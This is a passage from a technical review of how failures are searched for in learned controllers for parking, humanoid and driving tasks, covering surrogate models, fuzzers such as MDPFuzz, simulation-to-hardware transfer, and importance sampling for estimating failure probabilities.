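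Much of the gain comes from one car model, where ARIsTEO succeeded in 95% of its attempts and S-Taliro in 8%. ARIsTEO showed no gain on two smart-home models, where both tools succeeded less than 10% of the time. Menghi and colleagues suggest those models were harder to approximate because they had more outputs and shorter simulations.

ARIsTEO also needed 31.3% less time according to the paper, but Menghi and colleagues calculated these times instead of measuring them. They counted iterations on the quick models and multiplied by the time an iteration takes on the satellite model, which is 8,336 seconds for S-Taliro and 9,865 for ARIsTEO after a longer first one. The estimated averages were about 25 hours for S-Taliro and 19 for ARIsTEO, a reduction of 24%. (The 31.3% may be the extra time that S-Taliro needed, relative to ARIsTEO.)

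The surrogate thus adds about 25 minutes to each iteration. This is only 18% of an iteration on the satellite model, but on a system whose runs take 30 seconds, it would be 50 times as long as a run. Fitting would be quicker on a system with shorter records, but refitting after every run would be worthwhile only if it took seconds.

For every requirement it tested on the satellite model itself, ARIsTEO found a violation in its first iteration, after about four hours. S-Taliro found no violation of the two strictest requirements in four hours. But only two or three runs of this model fit in that time, so S-Taliro had little chance of finding one.

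SAMOTA (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022, *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*) builds surrogates while testing driving systems that have to meet several safety requirements at once. It combines two searches, which *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes. The global search trains surrogates on all the tests run so far and looks for the best test for each requirement not yet violated. The local search groups promising tests into clusters and trains a separate surrogate for each cluster. A local surrogate only has to be accurate in a small area, so it can capture details that a global one would smooth over. SAMOTA then adds the results of new simulator runs to the training data.

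Ul Haq and colleagues tested SAMOTA in the CARLA simulator on Pylot, a driving system made up of several neural networks. In over 300 hours of computing, SAMOTA found safety violations significantly more effectively and efficiently than random search and other many-objective search methods given the same time.

Xu and colleagues took their Kriging, polynomial and radial basis function models from SAMOTA, but trained them only once, on a fixed log. The models' poor results on Parking are therefore weak evidence against SAMOTA, which retrains its models as new results come in.

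Building a surrogate during testing is practical only if a test has a fairly short description. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) presents a method that changes the surroundings while the car is driving, so a single test can be a sequence of up to 2,500 actions. The paper leaves SAMOTA out of its comparison on the grounds that accurate surrogates are unrealistic for such long inputs. A surrogate is much easier to build for a configuration of 24 or 47 numbers.

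### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzzing runs random inputs and keeps changing the most promising ones. Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for learned controllers, in 2022. It has no surrogate, so it runs every candidate in the simulator. The rewards and states from those runs guide its search.

MDPFuzz first measures how sensitive each starting situation is. It runs the situation, shifts it slightly, runs it again, and records the change in total reward. If the change is 30 for one situation and 10 for another, MDPFuzz is three times as likely to select the first for mutation. It keeps the mutated situation if the reward falls or if the controller passes through an unusual sequence of states. To measure how usual a sequence $s_0, s_1, \dots$ is, it computes

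$$p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)},$$

where the densities $p$ come from Gaussian mixture models, which describe the states seen so far as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. A low value means that the controller has rarely behaved in this way before.

Pang and colleagues reported that this coverage guidance helped the fuzzer find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original code. In one task, where several agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding, the program stored the final state of each run instead of the starting state, so later tests began from situations the agents had already solved or failed. After correcting the errors, they found that a plain fuzzer without coverage guidance beat MDPFuzz on three of the four original tasks.

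They then rewrote both fuzzers and ran them for 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The plain fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven, including 33% more on a driving task in CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Computing coverage more than doubled the total time on every task except the CARLA one, where the simulator was so slow that the extra time made little difference. Trying different settings for the mixture models did not change the conclusion.

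Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so using the reward to guide mutations helps. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the controller failed on about 0.5% of starting situations. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped its failures with four million runs and found them concentrated in certain areas, but the fuzzers did not exploit this.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment on Parking, MDPFuzz did no better than random testing. It found 0.5 new failures, or 0.7 without coverage guidance. But the experiment allowed only 50 runs, which is very few for a fuzzer. In the replicability study, the fuzzers used the first 1,000 situations just to fill the pool from which they choose. Xu and colleagues' comparison shows that fuzzing is unsuitable when runs are scarce, but not how it would compare with a surrogate over thousands of runs.

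### Prior Random Testing

People often know which starting situations are hard before they test anything. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses this knowledge in Prior Random Testing, which starts with the hardest tasks and then spreads its tests over the rest of the input space. The method needs only a range for each setting and a guess about which values are hardest, without a training log, rewards or a model.

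The method chooses one setting at a time, picking a value far from those already tested. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest tests, but the end of the range, 1, is 0.3 away. The next test therefore uses a value at or near 1, and the one after that uses a value near 0.5. The method chooses the remaining settings using only earlier tests that had a similar value for the first setting, so that the combinations also vary.

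This procedure tends to test the ends of each range early. In Cart Pole, where the controller moves a cart to balance a pole, the ends are the hardest starts, because the cart is far from the centre and the pole is already tilting. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the hardest start is at rest near the bottom. For that task, Lin and colleagues swap the ends of each range with its middle.

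They tested controllers that failed on fewer than 0.3% of random tests. The Humanoid task was similar to the one in the other studies but had a narrower range of starting poses. These are the average numbers of tests needed to find the first failure:

| Task | Failure rate | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.23% | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.16% | 533 | 616 | 70 |
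| Mountain Car | 0.06% | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 0.11% | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% fewer tests than random testing on Humanoid and at least 80% fewer on the other tasks, and all these differences are statistically significant. Its lead on Humanoid over two other methods, MAP-Elites and a fuzzer called CureFuzz, is not statistically significant.

On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed about 2,100 tests, almost as many as random testing, including 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues supplied to it beforehand. It seems to win only because its count leaves those out. Preparing the same number for Humanoid would have taken more than 12 days because of the coverage calculation, so they switched that calculation off.

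The guess about the hardest values does not have to be exact. In Mountain Car, the failures were some distance from the point Lin and colleagues had chosen, and the method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random testing. They also mapped the failures of controllers trained with eight algorithms on the three smaller tasks. Most failures formed blocks in the areas they expected to be hard, but some were isolated points elsewhere. The method spreads out its later tests, so it may find these isolated failures too, though not quickly.

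On Cart Pole, Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz took much longer than random testing to find a first failure, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb found that it produced more failures in 5,000 tests. Once a fuzzer has found one failure, it can produce many more by slightly changing the failing test, which raises the total but does not help it find the first. Every passing Cart Pole test also earns the same reward, so the reward cannot guide the fuzzer until a test fails.

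### When no surrogate is needed

Simulation was so fast in Lin and colleagues' experiments that even random testing found its first failure in 10 to 15 seconds on the three smaller tasks and in six and a half minutes on Humanoid. A single DreamTest model takes longer than that to train. Training an ensemble for Parking takes 200 minutes, and random testing would find almost 900 failures in that time if simulation were as fast and failures as frequent as with Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole controller. For tasks where random testing finds failures this quickly, Prior Random Testing is a better choice than a surrogate if the tester knows what makes a situation hard, and a plain fuzzer is reasonable if the goal is to collect many failures.

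A surrogate also saves less when failures are common. On Xu and colleagues' Humanoid task, the best method without a surrogate needed 12.5 runs to find each new failure, and the DreamTest ensemble needed 2.3. Even if each run took 30 seconds, the ensemble would have to find about 40 failures to save as much time as its training took, compared with about five for ranking on Parking.

Driving is the clearest case for a surrogate, because each run takes about 30 seconds and random testing finds few new failures. Prior Random Testing would also be harder to apply there, because it assumes that each setting can vary independently within its range, while the pieces of a road must follow rules that link them. Lin and colleagues suggest discarding invalid tests, but many random combinations of road pieces break these rules.

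Nobody has compared Prior Random Testing with Indago or DreamTest, so it is unclear how much of a surrogate's advantage on Parking a tester could get just by starting with awkward angles and crowded spots. Trying this first would take little extra time, because one simulator can complete 400 runs of 30 seconds each during the 200 minutes an ensemble takes to train. That is enough for random testing to find about four new failures.

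## Are the failures found new, real and distinct?

A search can find many failures that are of little use to a developer. The training log may already contain them, they may occur only in the simulator, or they may all have the same cause.

### Failures already in the log

With ten DreamTest models, the genetic algorithm found 36.8 Driving failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact copies from the training log. According to Xu and colleagues, the other 3.8 covered only about one cluster of behaviour, while ranking with the same models reached almost five clusters.

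Xu and colleagues suspect that DreamTest's accuracy kept its search from moving away from logged roads, and an example shows how this could happen. Suppose the controller fails 70% of the time on a logged road and 60% of the time on every slightly changed version of it. A perfectly accurate surrogate gives the logged road the highest score, so the search returns it. Now suppose the surrogate's scores are off by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The best of several hundred changed roads will score close to 0.8, which beats the logged road's score three times out of four. In those cases the search returns a new road on which the controller still fails 60% of the time.

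Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their other results only partly support it. They plan to make the search account for novelty. The simplest way would be to reject any proposal that matches a logged failure before simulating it.

### Does searching add anything to replay?

A copied failure reveals a weakness that the finished controller still has, but a tester can find it without a surrogate by rerunning the failures in the log. When Biagiola and Tonella did this on Parking, they found 31 failures on average, compared with 13 for Indago's best hill climbing setting and 27 for its best genetic setting.

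However, replay can only use what the log contains. After Biagiola and Tonella dropped the first 30% of the Parking log, 206 failures remained. If each repetition replayed 100 of them, to match the other methods, rerunning all 206 would produce about 64 failures and leave no more to replay.

Biagiola and Tonella also measured whether replay and search find different failures. They put the failures from both into the same clusters and calculated the Gini purity of each cluster,

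$$G = p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of the cluster's failures that came from replay. The purity is 1 if all the failures came from one method and 0.5 if each method contributed half. The average was 68% for hill climbing and 81% for the genetic algorithm, which is what splits of about 80 to 20 and 89 to 11 would give. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that replay and search complement each other well and recommend using both.

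This conclusion is too strong for Parking. The support given is that purity was always above 50%, but with two methods it can never be lower than that. Purity also rises when one method finds more failures than the other. If 31 replayed failures and 13 from hill climbing were mixed at random, the expected purity would be about 58%, close to the 60% measured for the Parking configurations.

On Parking, the genetic algorithm found no new kind of configuration, since replay reached every cluster and the genetic algorithm reached only half of them. Its configurations still had a purity of 82%, far above the 50% expected from random mixing, because of the clusters that only replay reached. On Humanoid, both searches reached clusters that replay missed, although each found only a few failures per repetition.

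The controllers trained on easier versions of the tasks provide better evidence that a search can find new failures. In these controllers, replay found only 1, 1 and 2 failures on Parking, Humanoid and Driving, while hill climbing with the near-miss regressor found 3, 12 and 10, as reported earlier. Hill climbing started from random configurations, so it could not have returned a seed from the log.

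### How different is a new failure?

Xu and colleagues count a failure as new unless its configuration matches a logged failure in every setting after rounding to four decimal places. This excludes exact copies but allows tiny variations. In Parking, changing the heading from 0.5 to 0.5001 turns the car by 0.036 degrees, and the failure counts as new. In Humanoid, changing one of the 47 numbers by 0.0001 is enough.

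Xu and colleagues recognise this problem, which is one reason they also count clusters of behaviour. A tester could also try configurations between the new failure and the nearest logged one. For example, if the controller fails with headings of 0.50 and 0.60, the tester can try 0.55. A pass suggests two separate failing regions, while a failure suggests that both belong to the same one. This check requires extra runs and works only for continuous settings, not for discrete ones such as the choice of parking spot.

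### Outdated outcomes

When Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the finished controller, 2.0% of the outcomes changed on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on Driving. The overall percentages look small because most logged episodes are passes that remained passes. The recorded failures, which seeded searches rely on, changed much more often:

| Task | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Share of recorded failures that became passes |
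|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 71 | 20 | about 60% |
| Humanoid | 439 | 406 | about 59% |
| Driving | 227 | 291 | about 38% |

(The last column assumes that the rerun configurations had the same failure rate as the whole log.)

On Parking, most changes were from failure to pass, as one would expect from a controller that had improved. Biagiola and Tonella treat the Parking simulator as deterministic, so chance in the simulator should not have contributed. The Humanoid and Driving simulators do vary between runs, and Xu and colleagues reran each configuration only once. If a configuration fails with probability $p$ and the controller does not change at all, two runs will still disagree with probability

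$$2p(1-p),$$

which is 42% when $p = 0.3$. Chance alone should also produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The Humanoid figures of 439 and 406 fit this, so many of the changes there may come from the simulator rather than from outdated records. On Driving, more passes became failures than the reverse, which neither chance nor an improving controller explains well.

Outdated outcomes did not change which surrogate scored higher. With the new outcomes on Parking, DreamTest's AUPRC fell from 0.156 to 0.120 and the perceptron's from 0.074 to 0.061. Failures were also rarer in the new outcomes, which lowers the AUPRC of any ranking.

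### Repeated runs

The difference between Biagiola and Tonella's majority rule (at least six failures in ten runs) and Xu and colleagues' single run depends on how often a configuration fails:

| True probability of failure | Counted after one run | Counted after ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | more than 99% |

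Suppose a search proposes 50 configurations that each fail 20% of the time. Running each once will produce about ten failures, but the majority rule will usually count none. Those failures reflect a real weakness, although a developer who reruns one of them will usually see a pass.

The majority rule selects failures that a developer can reproduce, but it also discards most configurations that fail 30% of the time. For a robot that could injure someone by falling, a 30% failure rate is far too high. Reporting the number of failures out of ten would preserve this information.

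Running each configuration ten times also takes many runs, 500 for 50 tests. A tester could instead run each test once and repeat only the failures nine more times. With ten initial failures, this takes 140 runs, but it misses configurations that sometimes fail and happened to pass the first time.

### Tests that no controller could pass

Biagiola and Tonella used the extra training described at the start to rule out impossible tasks, but their results do not show that the training repaired the controllers. A controller can learn to handle the roads it practises on and still fail on similar ones, or get worse at roads it used to complete. Biagiola and Tonella do not report how the retrained controllers performed on other configurations.

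### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

Neither Biagiola and Tonella nor Xu and colleagues ran their failing configurations on hardware. The closest measurements are in *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), which used Donkey Car, the same platform as the Driving task. It compared a physical 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. The three neural networks used had learned to stay on the road by imitating a human driver, and all could drive 50 laps without leaving it.

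To cause failures, Stocco and colleagues distorted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness. Each of the 285 tests consisted of one lap in the simulator and one on the real track. They scored each lap by whether the car left the road, whether it recovered, and how early this happened. The two scores were equal in 58% of the tests. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

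The 58% includes laps that passed both in simulation and on the real track, so it is not the share of simulated failures that recurred. By a rough estimate from the published counts, about 180 of the nearly 200 tests that failed in simulation also failed on the physical car, or around 90%. That share is less impressive given that the distortions were strong enough to make 72% of all the physical tests fail. Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real track.

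The simulator was less reliable for adversarial attacks that added a misleading pattern to every image. The simulated cars failed in 32 of 36 tests and the physical cars in 22. One network failed eight times in simulation and never on the track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural variation and noise in real images make the attacks less effective.

Some of the differences may come from the controllers rather than the simulator, because Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately for the simulated and the physical car, using images from each setting.

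A newer study also found that simulated failures were more trustworthy than simulated passes. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small wheeled robot that follows a track using its camera. They placed patches of noise over less than 10% of each image and tried 60 noise patterns on the real robot, 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that had not. The simulator's precision was 0.95, meaning that nearly all of its failures recurred on the real robot, but its recall was only 0.67, meaning that it missed about a third of the real robot's failures.

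Because the sample was split evenly between patterns that passed and failed in simulation, these two values imply that nearly half of the patterns that passed in simulation failed on the real robot. The recall also depends on this split. If 70% of the patterns had failed in simulation, the median rate for the search, the same real-robot failure rates in each group would give a recall of about 0.83.

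These results are encouraging for failure searches, which need simulated failures to be real, not simulated passes to be safe. But both studies altered camera images, while Indago and DreamTest change the starting situation, so the 90% and 95% may not apply to them. Simulation can also be much less accurate. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) reports that a predictor based only on simulation found failures with 11% and 36% accuracy in two examples. Adding a small amount of hardware data raised this to 89% and 100%.

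Humanoid failures may be especially hard to reproduce on a physical robot, because the valid starting poses are nearly identical and motors and sensors may not be precise enough to recreate a particular one. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, notes that hardware variation and sensor noise can change the outcome even when the inputs are nominally the same. A tester could first check in simulation whether the robot also falls from slightly different poses. Near-duplicate failures are useful for this check, though they add little to a count of new failures.

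The controller can also change before it reaches the vehicle. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, report that a network may behave differently after engineers compress it and adapt it to the vehicle's limited computing power. Tests in even a perfect simulator would then use a slightly different controller from the one in the vehicle.

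### Choosing what to test on hardware

Physical tests are slow, so testers must choose which simulated results to check. Stocco and colleagues chose among the simulated passes using the network's uncertainty about its steering, which they estimated by running the network several times on each image with dropout. Testing only the more uncertain half on the real track would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. The method requires access to the controller's internals, so a strictly black-box tester could not use it.

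A tester with no hardware can check failures in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but it can also remove a real failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces. If all three simulators leave out the same effect, such as the delay between a steering command and the wheels turning, their agreement is no evidence about that effect.

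In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), practitioners said that failures generated in simulation matched ones they had seen on real robots, but they also recommended retesting in the real world. Their comparison is expert opinion rather than a measured rate of agreement between simulation and real robots.

Passing results need more caution. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write robot programs, notes that researchers rarely measure whether a simulated pass carries over to the robot. It describes a controller for robotic endoscopy that seemed to work on recorded data, but on the physical robot, all 16 insertion attempts ended in an emergency stop.

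### From clusters to causes

Even if every failure is new and real, the number of clusters is not the number of defects, because a cluster groups failures that look alike, and failures with the same cause can look different. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters are only a proxy for distinct root causes.

Suppose the Parking controller always begins its turn too late. It hits any car beside the target spot. If the neighbouring spots are empty, it ends up at the wrong angle and runs out of time correcting the angle. The trajectories may fall into different clusters, although one defect explains both. Conversely, a Driving controller might leave the road at a sharp bend because it enters too fast or because it misjudges the bend's direction. The crashes could look almost identical and fall into one cluster, but a developer would have to fix two problems.

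Biagiola and Tonella's Humanoid examples are hard to interpret. In one, the robot falls steadily and is down after just over 70 steps. In another, it nearly falls after about 120 steps, recovers, and finally falls after about 200. The two falls could come from separate weaknesses, or from the same weakness in balance with one start harder than the other.

A tester can find which settings a failure depends on by changing one part of the failing configuration at a time. If removing the car in spot 19 turns a Parking failure into a pass, that car was necessary for the failure. Grouping failures by the settings they depend on brings a developer closer to the cause than grouping them by trajectory, though the late turn in the example would still be split into two groups.

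The tester could also look for shared causes by retraining a copy of the controller on some of the failures from one cluster, then running it on the rest of that cluster. If it still fails many of those tests, the cluster may contain several defects. If it also starts to pass tests from another cluster, the two clusters may share a cause. The result would not be conclusive, because extra training can also improve the controller in general.

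Biagiola and Tonella suggest that retraining on the failures Indago finds could improve a controller, and Xu and colleagues expect retraining to be more effective with a larger and more varied set. Neither study tests this. A fair test of whether variety helps would take the same number of failures from a varied search, such as hill climbing, and a repetitive one, such as the genetic algorithm, then retrain one copy of the controller on each set for the same number of episodes.

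The tester would then run both copies on failures from a third source, such as random testing, because held-out failures from either search would favour the copy trained on that search's results. The tester should also run both copies on configurations that the original controller passed, since further training can make a controller fail where it used to succeed.

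## Can the tests say how often the controller will fail?

The best of Indago's searches made the Parking controller fail in 27 of 100 tests, while random testing produced about one failure in 100. The 27% measures how well the search finds hard configurations, not how often the controller fails in use. Estimating the failure rate in use requires choosing tests differently and knowing how often each kind of situation occurs.

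### Three aims of safety validation

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing input that is most likely to occur in use. Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail overall. If $p(x)$ is the probability that configuration $x$ occurs in use, and $r(x)$ is the probability that the controller fails on it, the failure probability is

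$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

Indago, Indago-Nexus and DreamTest all do falsification, the only one of the three tasks that does not need $p$.

The share of tests that fail can be very different from the failure probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. The network is part of a landing system but is not itself a controller. They used a surrogate model to choose 999 tests, and 571 (57%) failed. They estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, so 999 random tests would have produced about six failures.

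They also show that the tests that fail most often do not give the best estimate. On an artificial problem with two separate failing regions, one less likely to occur than the other, they compared different ways of choosing 90 tests:

| Where the next test goes | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the surrogate is most uncertain | 4% | 4% |
| The edge of the predicted failing region | 41% | 94% |
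| Inside the predicted failing region | 71% | 22% |
| Each of these in turn | 30% | 4% |

A tester who looks only for failures can use the whole test budget on one region of inputs and misjudge how often the controller fails elsewhere. Spreading the tests out revealed few failures but gave a good estimate of the failure rate.

### Calibration

A surrogate is calibrated if its scores match the observed failure frequencies. For example, of 1,000 configurations with a score of 0.2, about 200 should fail. With a calibrated surrogate, a tester could draw a large sample from $p$ and average the scores to estimate the failure probability without running the simulator.

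Indago's classifier is not calibrated because its training gives failures extra weight. This weighting multiplies the odds of failure, $r/(1-r)$, by $w_{\text{fail}}/w_{\text{pass}}$, so dividing by that ratio corrects for it. In the earlier example, the ratio is about 38. A score of 0.81 corresponds to odds of 4.3, and dividing by 38 gives odds of 0.11, or a probability of about 10%.

Other distortions remain after this correction. Judging by the logged configurations that Xu and colleagues reran, a surrogate that matched the Parking log perfectly would predict almost twice the finished controller's actual failure rate. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker versions of a controller usually overestimates the chance of failure.

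Calibration matters most at low scores, where it is also hardest to check. To find out whether configurations with a score of 0.001 fail once in a thousand runs, the tester needs several thousand runs on such configurations. Most situations in use may have scores this low, so a small error in these scores can greatly change the estimate of the overall failure rate.

### What random tests can show

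Random tests drawn from $p$ need no surrogate and no calibration. Suppose that $n$ of them produce no failures. If the failure probability were $P_{\text{fail}}$, this would happen with probability $(1-P_{\text{fail}})^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-P_{\text{fail}})^n = 0.05, \qquad P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

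After 100 runs without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. If one of 100 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

The runs used to estimate the failure rate have to be new ones, made after training ends. In Biagiola and Tonella's study, training ended once the controller had succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes. Those successes do not establish a failure rate below 3%, because the controller was still changing during those episodes and a lucky streak could have ended training.

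The number of runs needed also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues give a bound for the same situation based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. Because this bound doesn't use the fact that failures are rare, it requires about 18,400 failure-free runs to rule out a failure probability of 1%.

For very reliable systems, even the $3/n$ bound requires a lot of testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

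### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines guided tests with a correction. The tester draws configurations from a distribution $q$ that favours likely failures, then gives each failure a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ shows why this works:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x).$$

The last expression is the average weighted outcome of tests drawn from $q$. With $n$ tests, and $c_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

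$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose that 2% of the situations in use are hard and make the controller fail half the time. The other 98% are easy, and the controller fails in one of a thousand. The true failure probability is

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.001 = 1.098\%.$$

A tester runs 500 hard and 500 easy situations. On average, 250 of the hard ones and 0.5 of the easy ones fail, for a raw failure rate of about 25%. Each group made up half of the tests, so the weights are $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ for hard situations and $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$ for easy ones. The weighted estimate is

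$$\frac{250 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 1.96}{1000} = 1.098\%.$$

The estimate is correct on average, but individual results vary. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate after 1,000 tests, in percentage points, if the tester picks the group for each test at random:

| Share of tests that are hard | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2% (random testing) | 0.33 |
| 31% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.15 |
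| 91% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

Running equal numbers of tests from each group takes about a fifth as many runs as random testing for the same precision. Precision is best when 31% of the tests come from the hard group, although a tester looking for failures would take all of them from there. When the hard group's share of the tests reaches 91%, which is its share of all failures in use, the method has no advantage over random testing.

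Uesato and colleagues prove the general rule behind the 31%, which is that the variance is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$. The square root keeps more tests in the easy group than sampling in proportion to $p(x)r(x)$ would, because each rare failure there carries a large weight.

The tester also has to know $q$. Hill climbing and genetic algorithms don't provide the probability of generating each configuration, so there is no simple way to weight the failures they find. Ranking has a different problem, because a configuration with a median score has almost no chance of being the best of 10,000 random draws. Choosing only the best one effectively sets $q$ to zero for most configurations.

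### When the surrogate rules out a group

The estimate is correct on average only if $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use. Suppose the surrogate gives every easy situation a score of zero, so all 1,000 tests come from the hard group. Each failure has a weight of 0.02, and the estimate is 1.0%. It leaves out the 0.098 percentage points from the easy group, which are about 9% of all failures.

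The missing part could be much larger without changing the estimate. If the controller failed on 1% of easy situations, the true failure probability would be 1.98%, but the estimate would still be 1.0%. The estimate would also look precise, because its standard deviation would be only 0.03 percentage points.

Giving the easy group a tiny share of the tests hardly helps. If 1% of the 1,000 tests are easy, about ten come from that group, and there is a 99% chance that none of them fails and the estimate is about 1.0%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 98 raises the estimate to 10.8%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs the tests once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. Corso and colleagues recommend treating large weights as a warning sign, but a tester who checks only the weights of the failures will usually see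 nothing unusual.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed a case of this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. A hand-written controller had to keep a pendulum upright while random forces pushed it. The pendulum could fall to the left or right, but one standard method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations, that method underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. Their own method, which chooses each push according to the pendulum's current state, produced falls in both directions and underestimated the probability by 4% on average.

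Missing one kind of failure therefore biases the estimate as well as leaving a weakness undiscovered. The remedy is to draw some of the tests directly from $p$. If a share $\alpha$ of the tests comes from the surrogate's distribution $s$ and the rest from $p$, then

$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, no failure can have a weight above 2. Even if the surrogate rules out the easy group, 49% of the tests still come from it.

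### Risk estimates for Humanoid and driving controllers

Uesato and colleagues applied importance sampling to the controllers for which they had trained their failure predictor. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a starting situation from $p$ and compute its failure score $f(x)$.
2. Accept it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the controller on the accepted situation and record whether it fails.
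4. Give each failure a weight of $Z/\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large random sample.

The procedure accepts a situation with probability 0.5 if its score is 0.25, and with probability 0.01 if its score is 0.0001. Rejecting a situation takes almost no computation, because only the surrogate has to be run.

The scores do not have to be calibrated. If every score is four times too high, $\sqrt{f}$ and $Z$ both double, and the weights stay the same. Errors that change the ranking make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as every situation where the controller can fail has a score above zero.

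To measure the savings, Uesato and colleagues first established the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. They then repeated each method many times and counted how often its estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate. To achieve this in 95% of repetitions, the methods needed:

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
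| Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

The surrogate reduced the number of episodes needed for the humanoid estimate by a factor of 34. Without it, the estimate would have taken more episodes than training the controller. But a factor of three is a wide margin, since the estimate for a controller that falls once in 110,000 episodes could be anywhere from one in 330,000 to about one in 37,000. The same surrogate reduced the number of humanoid episodes by a factor of about 3,000 in the search for a first failure. The savings are much smaller for the estimate because it has to account for all the failures, not just the easiest one to find.

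These results are good evidence that the predictor did not miss any large group of failures, because the estimates would otherwise have differed from the known rates. A tester without a reference of several million episodes cannot make this check. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using the result from those tests if they produce several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as random testing alone.

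They also used the method to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at even intervals during training, excluding the beginning. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester could only pick one of these at random. With importance sampling, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as this random choice. The latest version would not have been a safe choice either, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. Checking the result took 160,000 random episodes for each version, or 231 days of processor time.

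### Error bounds from 2026

Uesato and colleagues could report their accuracy because they knew the true rates. In practice, a tester needs a bound that can be computed from the tests alone. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for tests guided by a surrogate. They train a Gaussian process on simulator runs to locate a region where failures are likely, draw a share $\alpha$ of new tests from this region, and draw the rest from $p$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

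$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat{P} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

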